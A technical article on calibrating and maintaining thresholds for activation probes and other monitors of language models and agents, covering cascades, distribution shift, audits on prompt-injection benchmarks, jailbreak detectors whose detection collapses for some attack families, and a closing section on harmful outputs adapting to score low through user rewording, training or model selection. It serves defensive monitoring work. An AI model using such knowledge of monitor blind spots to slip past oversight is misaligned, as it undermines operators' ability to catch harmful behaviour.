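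A monitor's error rates can change greatly with the length of the text. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyber-attacks, then tested them on attacks within very long prompts. A mean-pooled linear probe missed 99% of these attacks, and a standard attention probe missed 88%. The probe they selected, which combines attention weights with the highest-scoring window of ten tokens, missed 3%. Taking the maximum score over a long text can also cause more false alarms, because each extra token is another chance of one. One variant that used the highest token scores flagged 1.9% of ordinary short prompts but 44% of ordinary long ones, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

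### Why the cost is small

A probe uses activations the monitored model has already computed, so it adds only the multiplications by its own weights. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the paper on Anthropic's two-stage classifiers, gives an example. A linear probe that reads every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B on the same token takes about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

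Pooling adds little overhead. A moving average requires storing one number between tokens, and an attention probe can keep running totals instead of going back over earlier text. Gao found that capturing one layer's activations in a model with 7 billion parameters caused no measurable delay when the model handled one text at a time, and a delay of 0.067% when it handled eight at once.

Kramár and colleagues found that including very long prompts made training 22 times as expensive, because the stored activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory. They therefore looked for pooling rules that work on long prompts after training on short ones.

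### Choosing the target

A monitor can be designed to detect a property of the request, something the model is about to do, or harm in a finished output, and each target needs different labels. For example, a probe trained to recognise requests for help with cyber-attacks will raise alarms in cases where the model refused and did nothing wrong. If the purpose is to stop an agent before it acts, the score must be available before the action, and tests should use only the information available to the probe by then.

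The operator should check whether a simpler signal does the same job as a probe. Activations are computed from the text the model has read, so they contain no information that an ideal reader of the same text would lack. A probe can still take less compute or be more accurate, but the operator has to test this. *Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) used a probe to predict when irrelevant details would lower a model's confidence in the correct answer to a physics problem. The probe's AUC was 0.760, statistically on par with the 0.727 of a classifier that used only the uncertainty in the model's output.

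### Choosing the alarm unit

The alarm unit is whatever a reviewer must check when an alarm goes off. If the reviewer reads the whole agent run, the unit is the run, even if the probe scores every step. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026), a step can be a token, a stage in the model's reasoning or a complete reply, and the monitor flags the sequence as soon as any step's score crosses the threshold.

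A false-alarm rate measured on single steps can badly understate the rate for runs. If each step of a safe run has a probability p of triggering a false alarm, and the steps are independent, then a run of n steps triggers at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each step has a 5% chance of triggering an alarm and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one alarm in a run is 23% for five steps, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. Steps in the same run are seldom independent, so the true figure for ten steps could be as low as 5%, if the same runs trigger an alarm at every step, or as high as 50%, if no run triggers more than one. Gao points out that more data on single steps cannot determine the true figure, because it depends on how the steps of a run vary together.

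The remedy is to give each run one score, usually its highest step score, and set the threshold on those scores. Suppose the step scores in the running example are independent and each run has ten steps. A 5% limit on false alarms per step gives a threshold of 1.64, while a 5% limit per run gives 2.57. The stricter threshold lowers the chance of catching any one harmful step from 64% to 28%. A run in which all ten steps are harmful would still trigger an alarm 96% of the time, because the probe has ten chances to catch it. Sensitivity therefore also depends on whether the limit applies per step or per run, and on whether harm is spread over a run or confined to one step.

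Scoring by run also reduces the effective sample size. With 300 safe runs of ten steps each, the team has 300 calibration scores instead of 3,000.

### How the Gemini study sets its threshold

Once the unit is fixed, the alarm budget depends on how much work the alarms create. A team that can review 100 of the 2,000 runs its agent completes each day has a budget of about 5% of runs. A team without a fixed limit can weight the errors instead, as Kramár and colleagues did in a January 2026 study.

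The chosen threshold minimised a weighted average of error rates on a validation set. False alarms on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on hard benign cases 2. The hard cases were harmless cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain a well-known data breach.

According to the study's description of its data, only two kinds of prompt entered validation, namely short ordinary prompts and short attacks. The weight of 2 therefore had no effect on the threshold, which minimised

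50 × false-alarm rate + 5 × miss rate

Lowering the threshold slightly is worthwhile if 5 times the added sensitivity exceeds 50 times the added false-alarm rate. The rule therefore flags a prompt when its likelihood ratio is above 50/5, or 10. An appendix also lists validation counts for longer and disguised attacks. If the researchers used those counts, the ratio of 10 would refer to a mixture of attack types.

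These weights apply to error rates within each group, not to numbers of prompts, so they don't make one false alarm ten times as bad as one miss. By the cost rule, a required ratio of 10 implies that one miss is as bad as about 100 false alarms if 1 prompt in 1,000 is an attack, and about 10,000 if 1 in 100,000 is. In the running example, a ratio of 10 gives a threshold of 2.15, the same as the earlier calculation in which one miss counted as 100 false alarms. An operator who copies the weights of 50 and 5 should check that the implied trade-off between misses and false alarms suits its own base rate.

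The validation set had 8,283 ordinary prompts and 483 attacks, so each missed attack added as much to the total as 1.7 false alarms. The search would therefore change the threshold to catch one more attack only if that added at most one false alarm.

An earlier version of the study gave misses a weight of 1, which raises the required likelihood ratio to 50. The selected probe then had a false-alarm rate of 0.2% on ordinary short prompts and a miss rate of 16.7% on short attacks, compared with 0.7% and 8.6% under the final weight of 5. Kramár and colleagues changed the weights because the earlier ones led to too many misses. They also tried a fixed cap on false alarms but found the results confusing, because small changes in the data could push a probe over the limit.

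Kramár and colleagues also used the same validation data to choose among 100 random starting points for each type of probe, keeping the one with the lowest validation error. Both uses of the data make that error optimistic. They reported results on separate test data that deliberately differed from the validation set. For example, the ordinary short prompts in the test set were all about coding, and those in the validation set were not. On the test data, keeping the best of the 100 starting points instead of a typical one reduced the weighted error by a median of only 0.3 percentage points. The best type of probe had a weighted error 3.9 points lower than the mean-pooled linear probe.

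### Escalating uncertain cases

A cascade sends some of the probe's cases to a more expensive monitor, so the probe's own false-alarm rate can be much higher.

Cunningham and colleagues describe two versions of Anthropic's cascade. The earlier one used a small language model as its first stage and a larger one as its second. To make the first stage sensitive, they set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from their own testers. To limit the share of conversations flagged, they set the second threshold so that the larger model, used alone, would flag 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

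The small model used about a third as much compute per exchange as the larger one and passed on about 10% of traffic to it. On average, the cascade therefore used about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much compute as running the larger model on every exchange, and the small model accounted for more than three-quarters of that. In the later version, a probe that needs almost no compute replaced the small model and passed on about 5.5% of traffic, so the total fell to about 0.055, or an eighth of the earlier figure. In a month-long trial on live traffic, this system would have refused 0.05% of queries.

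In the running example, a probe threshold of 1.60 sends 5.5% of safe outputs to the second monitor. Out of 100,000 outputs, the second monitor receives about 5,500 safe ones and 66 harmful ones. If it flags 90% of the harmful outputs it receives and 1% of the safe ones, reviewers get 59 harmful outputs and 55 false alarms. With the probe alone, at a threshold of 2.33, they would get 37 harmful outputs and about 1,000 false alarms.

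The second monitor never receives the 34 harmful outputs that the probe misses, so the cascade's sensitivity can't exceed the probe's. The second monitor's 1% false positive rate also has to be measured on the safe outputs that the probe flags, which are the most suspicious-looking ones. If the second monitor flagged 10% of those, reviewers would have about 550 false alarms.

Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds on the probe's score. The probe passes prompts below the lower threshold and flags those above the upper one, and a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classifies the rest. To find the thresholds, they start from a policy that sends every prompt to the language model. They then gradually assign prompts to the probe, passing those with the lowest scores as safe and flagging those with the highest as attacks. At each step, they expand whichever group adds less weighted error per language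 model call avoided. The error can fall during this process because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong.

At its lowest error, the cascade sends about 8% of prompts to the language model and makes fewer weighted errors than either monitor alone. An appendix gives the share as about 3%, a difference the study does not explain. A stronger reason for caution about the ranking is that the confidence intervals are wide and mostly overlap, and Kramár and colleagues warn readers not to rely on the apparent order of the methods. They also swept the thresholds on the test data to plot the results. They consider this harmless because they varied only one quantity, but the lowest point on a curve drawn from test data still probably understates the error somewhat.

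Oldfield and colleagues built a cascade entirely from activations. A linear probe estimates the probability that a prompt is harmful, and the monitor stops if that probability is close enough to 0 or 1. Otherwise it adds terms for combinations of activations, one level at a time, until the answer is clear or no terms remain. On a public set of harmful and harmless prompts, this performed about as well as computing every term for every prompt. But the band of uncertain cases is symmetrical around 50%, which would be a strange choice for an operator who considers a miss far worse than a false alarm.

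### An audit of four monitors

A monitor that does well on a ranking measure may not do well once these choices are made. Gao's audit compared three monitors at a fixed threshold on each of four tasks: one that used only visible text and other observable information, a probe, and a joint monitor that combined the two. Gao set all thresholds using the order-statistic rule with 95% confidence before looking at the test scores.

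The first task used the high-stakes requests that McKenzie and colleagues collected. In the second, the monitor predicted whether a small Llama model would refuse a request. The third used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent reads tool output containing a planted instruction. The monitor predicted whether the agent would carry out that instruction. The fourth used ST-WebAgentBench, and the monitor predicted whether an agent working in a web browser would fail at its task.

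This table gives the results for the joint monitors. Each of the last two columns shows the share of positives detected and, after the slash, the false-alarm rate on the test set.

| Task | Safe calibration units | AUC | 5% budget | 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 69 | 0.957 | 64% / 0.7% | 74% / 2.3% |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.935 | 72% / 2.4% | 78% / 9.1% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0.799 | 3% / 0% | 58% / 20.0% |
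| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold |

Gao required in advance that a monitor detect at least 80% of positives at each budget, and none did. The probes were still useful. At the 5% budget, the text monitor detected 38% of positives among the high-stakes requests, and the joint monitor detected 64%. For refusals, they detected 61% and 72%.

A second AgentDojo probe, which averaged activations over the whole request, had an AUC of 0.92 but detected none of the 38 positive cases at the 5% budget. It detected 4 at the 10% budget. With so few cases, its true sensitivity at the 5% budget could still be as high as 9%.

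Part of the explanation is that the AUC of 0.92 compares single attempts, whereas Gao ran the agent ten times on each case and set the threshold using the highest score among each case's safe attempts. Of the 82 test cases, 31 had both safe and unsafe attempts, so they counted towards both the false-alarm rate and the detection rate. When Gao repeated the analysis with one attempt per case and a new threshold, the text monitor detected 5 of 14 positive cases at the 5% budget, compared with 2 of 38 with ten attempts. The two sets of cases differ, so the comparison is not clean, but it shows that results for retried tasks do not carry over to an agent that tries once.

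### Three reasons a threshold fails

Gao's audit separates three problems that call for different remedies.

ST-WebAgentBench had too few negatives for calibration. Runs based on the same task template counted as one unit, which left only 23 independent safe units, and even a 10% budget requires 29. The test portion had 2,237 scored steps but only 28 safe templates, so the large number of steps didn't help. Collecting more independent tasks would solve this problem.

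A threshold can stay within the false-positive budget and still miss many positives, because the highest-scoring safe cases score above them. The refusal monitor had plenty of safe cases, but a less cautious 5% threshold, without the 95% guarantee, would have raised the probe's detection rate only from 72% to 75%. Detecting many more positives within the budget would require a better probe.

The evidence of overlap is weaker for the high-stakes requests. With 69 safe cases, the rule set the 5% threshold at their highest score, and the false-alarm rate on the test set was only 0.7%. The 64% detection rate therefore understates what the monitor could achieve at an actual false-alarm rate of 5%, and more calibration data would probably have raised it.

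AgentDojo had enough safe calibration cases for a 10% false-alarm budget, but on the test set the false-alarm rate was 18.7% for the probe (14 of 75 cases) and 20% for the joint monitor. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same population, the probe would have had only a 0.2% chance of raising 14 or more false alarms, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. The two sets used different user tasks, and adding more cases like those in the calibration set would not have helped.

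An overall false-alarm rate can also hide a concentration of false alarms in one type of task. At the 5% budget, the text monitor raised two false alarms on AgentDojo, both on tasks in the messaging program Slack. Its false-alarm rate was 2.7% overall but 14% on the Slack tasks.

Choosing a probe by its AUC may make the overlap worse. Gao retrained the refusal probe specifically to do well at false-alarm rates below 10%. Its AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% budget it detected 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. Gao got this exploratory result after seeing the test data, and a similar attempt for the 5% budget lowered detection from 72% to 57%.

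The audit has one author, and its agent tests are small. AgentDojo had 38 positive cases, two fewer than the minimum Gao had set, and both agent tests used one layer of one 7-billion-parameter model. Gao had already seen earlier results on the benchmarks for high-stakes requests and refusals, so those analyses were retrospective. Of the 969 refusal requests in the test set, 207 also appeared in the training data, although results on the other 762 were similar. Gao did not choose the four tasks at random and makes no claim about how often probes fail in general. The audit is good evidence that a high AUC does not guarantee a usable alarm, but it cannot show that usable alarms are rare.

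### A plan for 300 safe and 20 harmful runs

Suppose a company has a coding agent that completes 2,000 tasks a day. Reviewers have read the full logs of some past runs and labelled 300 as safe and 20 as harmful. The team also has a probe that it trained on other data, because 20 harmful runs would be too few for training (the Gemini probes used about 1,900 short attacks) and using them would leave none for testing.

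The team first writes down its target, which is to detect any action outside the user's request before the agent carries it out. A reviewer who receives an alarm will read the entire run, so the run is the alarm unit. A run's score is the highest value that the moving average of the probe's token scores reaches. The team also checks that the 300 safe runs come from different tasks, so that they count as independent.

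Next it works out which thresholds the safe runs can support at 95% confidence. The table assumes, as in the running example, that scores follow Normal(0,1) for safe runs and Normal(2,1) for harmful runs.

| Budget | Safe runs above the threshold | Expected false-alarm rate | Expected false alarms a day | Harmful runs caught, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.3% | 7 | 5 |
| 5% | 8 | 3.0% | 60 | 11 |
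| 10% | 21 | 7.3% | 146 | 14 |

The reviewers can read about 20 runs a day. If every alarm went straight to them, the team would have to use the 1% budget and expect to miss three-quarters of harmful runs. The team therefore chooses the 5% budget and sends the probe's alarms to a language model, which can easily read 60 to 100 runs a day.

The team sets this threshold without using the 20 harmful runs, so those runs can provide a fair test of it. If the probe catches 11 of them, the estimated sensitivity is 55%, with a 95% interval from 32% to 77%. The team should report that interval and not lower the threshold to catch a twelfth. It should also run a simple text classifier on the same 20 runs, although with so few cases, only a large difference between the two monitors would be convincing.

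The language model needs its own threshold, and the original data has too few relevant runs to set it, because only 8 of the 300 safe runs score high enough to reach the second stage. The team can collect more by labelling the runs that the probe passes on, about 60 a day. If 1 run in 1,000 is harmful, there are about 2 harmful runs a day, so nearly all of those 60 are safe, and after about five days the team has 300 safe runs of the kind that the language model will read. A 10% limit on false alarms among those runs would again leave 21 above the threshold. Reviewers would then receive about four false alarms a day, along with about one harmful run a day if the language model flags most of the harmful runs it reads. With the probe alone and a 1% limit on false alarms, they would receive about seven false alarms a day and one harmful run every two days.

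The team should not yet let the probe stop runs automatically. Even the strictest threshold the team can set from 300 safe runs would interrupt about seven legitimate tasks a day. The team would need about 3,000 safe runs to establish a limit of 0.1% on these interruptions, or two a day.

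## Keeping a threshold valid when the traffic changes

The false-alarm limits in that plan hold only while new runs come from the same population as the 300 labelled ones. A new product, a new language or a new version of the agent changes that population. The performance of a fixed threshold then depends on whether the change affects the share of harmful cases, the scores of safe cases or the scores of harmful cases.

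### Three changes and their effects

The table applies the running example's threshold of 2.33 to 100,000 outputs, first as calibrated and then after each change separately. Totals were calculated before rounding.

| Traffic | Harmful outputs caught | False alarms | Total flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As calibrated | 37 of 100 | 989 | 1,026 | 3.6% |
| Harmful outputs become ten times rarer | 4 of 10 | 990 | 994 | 0.4% |
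| Safe outputs score 0.5 higher | 37 of 100 | 3,359 | 3,396 | 1.1% |
| Harmful outputs score 0.5 lower | 20 of 100 | 989 | 1,010 | 2.0% |

If only the base rate changes, sensitivity and the false-alarm rate stay the same, but the positive predictive value and the threshold that minimises expected loss change. The false-alarm rate rises when safe outputs score higher (here from 1.0% to 3.4%), and sensitivity falls when harmful outputs score lower (here from 37% to 20%).

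The false-alarm rate can also rise when the mix of safe cases changes. The detector of hijacked agents flagged hard negatives over three times as often as ordinary benign sessions. Hard negatives made up 27% of the negatives in its test set, and its overall false-alarm rate was 19%. If they had made up half, the rate would have been 25%.

If confirmed alarms fall from 37 to 20 per 100,000 outputs, harmful outputs may have become about half as common, or the probe may be missing more of them. We can't tell which from the confirmed alarms. Under the cost rule, the threshold should be higher if harmful outputs are rarer, but a probe that misses more of them probably needs retraining.

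### Adjusting the threshold to a new base rate

Under the cost rule, the likelihood ratio required for an alarm rises in proportion to the odds against harm. If the costs stay the same and only the base rate moves, then

new required likelihood ratio = old required likelihood ratio × (old prior odds / new prior odds)

In the running example the likelihood ratio at a score x is exp(2x − 2), so

new threshold = old threshold + ½ ln(old prior odds / new prior odds)

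For other pairs of normal curves with a shared standard deviation, the factor ½ becomes the variance divided by the distance between the means.

Suppose a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms and the base rate falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. The prior odds shrink by a factor of 4,999/999, or 5.0, so the threshold rises by half the logarithm of that factor, 0.81, from 2.15 to 2.96. Of every 100,000 outputs, 20 are now harmful. At the old threshold, the probe would catch 9 of them and raise about 1,575 false alarms. Together, the misses and false alarms would be as bad as about 2,700 false alarms, compared with 2,000 if there were no probe. At the new threshold, the probe would catch 3 and raise about 156 false alarms, for a total equivalent to about 1,820.

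A probe trained by logistic regression gives a probability that depends on the base rate in its training data. Correcting it for the traffic's base rate means multiplying the odds by the prior odds in the traffic and dividing by the prior odds in the training set. If half of the training outputs were harmful, an output rated at 90% has uncorrected odds of 9. In traffic with one harmful output in 1,000, its corrected odds are 9/999, a probability of 0.9%. An operator with a threshold probability of 1/101 would not flag it, because that threshold corresponds to an uncorrected probability of 90.9%.

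Operators usually have to estimate the new base rate from reviewed alarms. If reviewers confirm 7 harmful outputs among the alarms from 100,000 outputs, and sensitivity is still 37%, then about 19 outputs were harmful in total, with a 95% interval from about 8 to 39. An operator who sets the threshold by a false-alarm budget can skip the adjustment.

### Thresholds set on curated prompts

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when the safe cases change. It tested four detectors that read a model's internal signals to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model produce content it would otherwise refuse. The tests covered four open chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and twelve families of attack.

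In one test, each detector's threshold was set so that 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, exceeded it. The thresholds were then applied to 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of messages that real users sent to a chatbot. MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts, had a false-alarm rate between 11.6% and 27.2% on the ToxicChat prompts, depending on the model. A linear probe's rate was between 12.4% and 19.8%. Chance could account for rates only up to about 9%.

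Some of MTK's harmless reference prompts and some of the probe's training prompts also came from Dolly. The calibration prompts were different Dolly prompts, but they still scored lower than real users' prompts. Calibration prompts therefore have to resemble the traffic as well as being separate from the training prompts. The small size of the calibration set did not cause the extra false alarms, since equally small samples of ToxicChat gave MTK a lower false-alarm rate.

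Resetting the thresholds on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts brought MTK's false-alarm rate on separate prompts to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but detection fell sharply. On Llama 2, MTK's average detection rate over the twelve attack families dropped from 96.5% to 57.0%. The linear probe's results were similar:

| Model | False alarms, Dolly threshold | Detection, Dolly threshold | False alarms, ToxicChat threshold | Detection, ToxicChat threshold |
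|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 3.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 2.8% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | about 5% | 40.3% |

The detectors had not become worse, because the higher detection rates had come with about 2.5 to 4 times the intended number of false alarms and were never achievable within a 5% false-alarm limit on real traffic. At a 1% limit, no detector's average detection rate exceeded 41.6% on any model.

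The averages also conceal large differences between attacks. These are MTK's detection rates for six of the twelve families after recalibration:

| Attack family | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJP (jailbreaks found in circulation) | 96% | 94% | 94% | 73% |
| PAIR (another language model refines the prompt) | 77% | 83% | 91% | 73% |
| AutoDAN (evolved templates) | 94% | 96% | 11% | 74% |
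| DrAttack (splits the request into parts) | 58% | 86% | 12% | 79% |
| Zulu (translates the request) | 3% | 75% | 69% | 11% |
| SAA (a template with an optimised suffix) | 11% | 0.2% | 100% | 3% |

If attackers on Llama 3 switched from AutoDAN to SAA, sensitivity would fall from 96% to almost nothing while the false-alarm rate stayed the same. The AUC does not reveal this problem, since it is 0.918 for SAA on Llama 3. On Llama 2, SAA prompts have such similar scores that detection rises from 11% to 100% as the false-alarm rate goes from 5.4% to 7.6%. A small error in the threshold could therefore make the difference between MTK detecting all SAA prompts and detecting almost none.

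An operator can respond to a missed attack by adding examples of it to the detector's reference data. When Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 harmful reference prompts with prompts resembling SAA, detection of SAA on Llama 3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other attack families fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the same change lowered SAA detection from 44% to 32% and average detection of the other families from 47% to 10%. After any such update, the operator has to reset the threshold and test every family again.

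### From one agent benchmark to another

Abbasi and colleagues set the thresholds of their trained detectors to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. AlignmentCheck, the released monitor prompt, has its own decision rule. Holding the measured error rates constant, precision falls with the attack rate as follows:

| Detector | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Precision at 50% attacks | At 10% | At 2% | At 0.1% |
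|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on tools and behaviour | 77% | 19% | 80% | 31% | 8% | 0.4% |
| Recurrent network on the sequence of tool calls | 68% | 4.5% | 94% | 63% | 24% | 1.5% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 88% | 3.8% | 96% | 72% | 32% | 2.3% |

The error rates themselves often changed between data sets. With the same prompt, model and decision rule, AlignmentCheck flagged 3.8% of negative sessions on AgentDojo (the source of its row in the table) and 31.3% on AgentDrift, a synthetic benchmark with many hard negatives.

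AgentDrift covers five domains, such as banking and coding, each with its own tools. The logistic regression's false-alarm rate was between 12% and 32% on domains included in its training, and between 50% and 72% on domains left out. Part of the increase occurred because sessions with only unfamiliar tools produced an input that never appeared in training, which added the same amount to each one's score, whether the session was safe or harmful. In a related test that hid all tool names, the recurrent network's false-alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 74%. A version trained with a fifth of the names hidden stayed between 5% and 7%.

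Moving to a different benchmark was worse. Detectors trained on AgentDrift had AUCs between 0.47 and 0.52 on AgentDojo, which is no better than chance. The logistic regression flagged 22.4% of benign sessions and 22.5% of hijacked ones. Changing the threshold can't help when the score no longer separates the two groups, so an operator should check that the score still ranks some local positives above benign sessions before recalibrating. Even a transfer within AgentDojo can fail, as it did in Gao's audit when the user tasks changed.

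Thresholds sometimes remain valid on new data. Bedi and colleagues moved their thresholds for omitted content between five sets of medical documents, aiming to leave, on average, at most 15% of a document's omissions unshown to the clinician. They met this limit in 19 of 20 transfers, and the exception reached 15.5%. They had required 95% confidence when setting the thresholds, which left a margin below the limit. They still recommend local recalibration, partly because a borrowed threshold may create more review work than necessary. The thresholds for unsupported claims had a smaller margin. On one data set, calibrating on short documents and testing on long ones gave a rate of 17.5%, above the same 15% limit.

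The order-statistic rule for false alarms leaves a similar margin, which shrinks as the calibration set grows. With 299 safe examples and a 1% limit, the expected false-alarm rate is 0.33%. For a threshold with that rate, safe scores in the running example could rise by about 0.39 before the rate exceeded the limit. With 10,000 examples, the expected rate is 0.84%, and scores could rise by only about 0.06. A team with plenty of data gets higher sensitivity but has more reason to watch for shift.

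### Watching a live threshold

The operator can measure the flag rate, the share of outputs that the probe flags, without labels, and it responds quickly to changes in safe traffic. In the running example, the operator expects about 1,026 flags in 100,000 outputs, with a standard deviation of about 32. A rise in the false-alarm rate from 1.0% to 1.2% would add about 200 flags, far more than chance would explain.

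An operator who checks every day needs to allow for the number of checks. If the traffic doesn't change, a daily test with a 5% chance of a false alarm has a 79% chance of raising at least one in 30 days. Sequential tests control the error over the whole period. One type is based on a series of bets that are fair if nothing has changed. In that case, a starting stake of 1 has at most a 5% chance of ever growing to 20, so the test raises an alarm at 20.

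*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) mainly tested a simpler method, which compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. Leong set the alarm level from 50 streams of harmless prompts without a shift.

Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones, such as paraphrased harmful requests or real jailbreaks. In 86.8% of 800 runs, the method raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream without a change. The other runs failed because of false alarms rather than missed changes. With a window of 100 scores, the alarm came an average of 39.7 prompts after the change. Depending on the safety classifier, 2.0% to 9.5% of unchanged 500-prompt streams caused a false alarm. At that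 rate, a service with 100,000 prompts a day could expect very roughly 4 to 19 false shift alarms daily.

Varied traffic makes false alarms more common. When Leong mixed harmless prompts from several sources, including code and creative writing, one classifier's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the threshold on a representative mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%.

The short delay also depends on an extreme change, in which mostly harmful prompts replace harmless ones all at once. In a simulation where only some prompts shifted, the same method detected the change 80% of the time only when at least 20% of the traffic shifted. A cumulative-sum test, which adds up small deviations until the total crosses a limit, could detect a shift in 4% of the traffic after about 930 prompts. But its reliability on varied traffic is unknown, because one run on mixed harmless prompts gave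 false alarms on practically every stream and another on 6.6%, and Leong did not explain the difference.

In Leong's trials, the betting test detected the change in all 120 streams that had one and raised no false alarms on 40 unchanged streams. Given the same reference scores, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov method detected the change sooner, after an average of 27.5 prompts compared with 35.7 for the betting test. The 5% guarantee also requires knowing the true mean of the reference scores, which an operator can only estimate.

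### Why the flag rate hides missed positives

The flag rate combines both groups:

flag rate = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate

At a base rate of 0.1%, sensitivity contributes at most 0.1 percentage points to the flag rate. If all harmful outputs in the running example began to score like safe ones, the probe would catch 1 of them instead of 37, and the expected number of flags would fall from 1,026 to 990, barely more than one standard deviation. Several weeks of data would reduce the noise but not show the cause, because a fall of 0.014 in the average safe score would have the same effect. Tests on the whole score distribution have the same problem, because the share of harmful outputs is one-fortieth of the smallest share detectable in Leong's simulation.

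To measure misses, the team has to label outputs that the probe did not flag. At a threshold of 2.33, about 63 of the 98,974 unflagged outputs are harmful, or 1 in 1,570. A random sample of 300 has only a 17% chance of containing one. If the team labels 3,000 and finds none, the rule of three puts an upper bound of about 0.1% on the harmful share, or 99 missed outputs. Since the probe caught 37, its sensitivity could still be as low as 27%.

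Sampling more heavily just below the threshold is more efficient. About 47 of the 63 missed outputs score between 1.00 and 2.33, so labelling 300 outputs in that range gives a 61% chance of finding at least one. To estimate the total, the team divides the number found in each score range by the share of that range it labelled, and adds the results. It also has to sample the lowest scores, because a new kind of attack may score no higher than ordinary traffic. The estimate for that range will be rough, because if the team labels 1% of it, each harmful output it finds adds 100 to the estimate.

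A language model can read a larger random sample than people can, but this helps only if it doesn't miss the same attacks as the probe. The team can also run a stored set of known attacks through the monitor every week and record how many it detects in each attack family. This would show if the monitor became less sensitive after an update to the monitored model, but it would not reveal new attacks.

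### Resetting the threshold

A team can reasonably reset the threshold at fixed intervals, such as monthly, and whenever the model, the probe or the product changes. If the share of harmful outputs is far below the allowed false-alarm rate, the team can apply the order-statistic rule to a fresh random sample of traffic without labelling it.

This shortcut becomes dangerous during a wave of attacks. If harmful outputs rose to 2% of traffic, a threshold reset to flag 1% of all outputs would move from 2.33 to about 2.60, and sensitivity would fall from 37% to 27%. A sudden rise in flags is therefore a reason to read some of the flagged outputs before resetting the threshold.

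Abbasi and colleagues also had mixed results with recalibration without labels. They used 200 unlabelled sessions from a new domain to restore each detector's previous alert rate. This lowered the logistic regression's average false-alarm rate to between 22% and 31%, but at an attack rate of 2%, the recurrent network caught only 12% to 27% of the attacks.

Another approach keeps the old labelled cases but gives more weight to those that resemble the new traffic. Leong estimated the weights with a classifier trained to tell old prompts from new ones by their internal representations. For three of the four safety classifiers, it separated the two sets perfectly, so every old case received the same minimum weight. The adjustment then did almost nothing, and no error message appeared. In one test with Llama Guard, an open safety model, compressing the representations to 32 dimensions raised the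 share of prompts whose true label was in the predicted set from 55.5% to 88.5%, against a target of 90%. A team that uses such weights should check that they vary, and then measure the error rates on newly labelled cases.

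## When the monitored system adapts to the monitor

A monitor can change the traffic it screens, but reweighting and recalibration assume that traffic changes for unrelated reasons. Medical threshold theory similarly assumes that the disease does not respond to the test. If a clinic moves its cut-off for fasting blood sugar from 98 to 95 mg/dL, nobody's blood sugar changes. Questionnaires fit this assumption less well, since a patient who fears losing a job can answer the PHQ-9 untruthfully, but most patients want help and have little reason to hide symptoms. A person who wants a language model to help with a cyber-attack has a strong reason to keep the monitor's score low.

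Harmful outputs can come to score lower through users' behaviour, through training, or through the choice of which model to release.

| Source of adaptation | How it lowers the scores of harmful outputs |
|---|---|
| Users rewrite requests | After a refusal, a user tries other wordings until one gets through |
| Training rewards low scores | The developer uses the monitor in training, so harmful outputs that it misses earn more reward than those it catches |
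| Selection of models | The developer tests many candidate models and releases one that passes, which may be a harmful model that the monitor happens to miss |

Users who rewrite requests usually intend to evade the monitor. Training and selection can have the same effect without anyone intending it.

### What an alarm is worth after adaptation

Suppose the mean score of harmful outputs in the running example falls from 2 to 1, while safe outputs score as before and the threshold stays at 2.33.

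| | Harmful mean of 2 | Harmful mean of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Sensitivity | 37% | 9% |
| Likelihood ratio of an alarm | 37 | 9 |
| Likelihood ratio of no alarm | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| Share of flagged outputs that are harmful | 3.6% | 0.9% |
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.76 |

The operator's guarantee on false alarms still holds, so the only loss is in detection. An alarm is now about a quarter as strong a sign of harm as it was before the change, and the absence of an alarm is almost uninformative. Of all outputs, 1 in 1,000 is harmful. Among unflagged outputs, the rate was 1 in 1,570 before the change and is 1 in 1,090 after it.

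To catch 37 harmful outputs per 100,000 again, the operator would have to lower the threshold to 1.33 and accept about 9,170 false alarms instead of 989. Whether the operator should do this depends on who else adapts.

### Strategic classification

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models adaptation as a game between two players. The first publishes a classifier. The second sees it and may change an input before it is classified, but making the change reduces the second player's payoff. In the opening example, a school selects pupils partly by the number of books at home, because that number correlates with success, and parents can respond by buying books that nobody reads. Acceptance is worth 1 to the second player and rejection −1, so that player will change a input that would be rejected if the change needed for acceptance reduces the payoff by less than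 2, and will choose the change that reduces it least.

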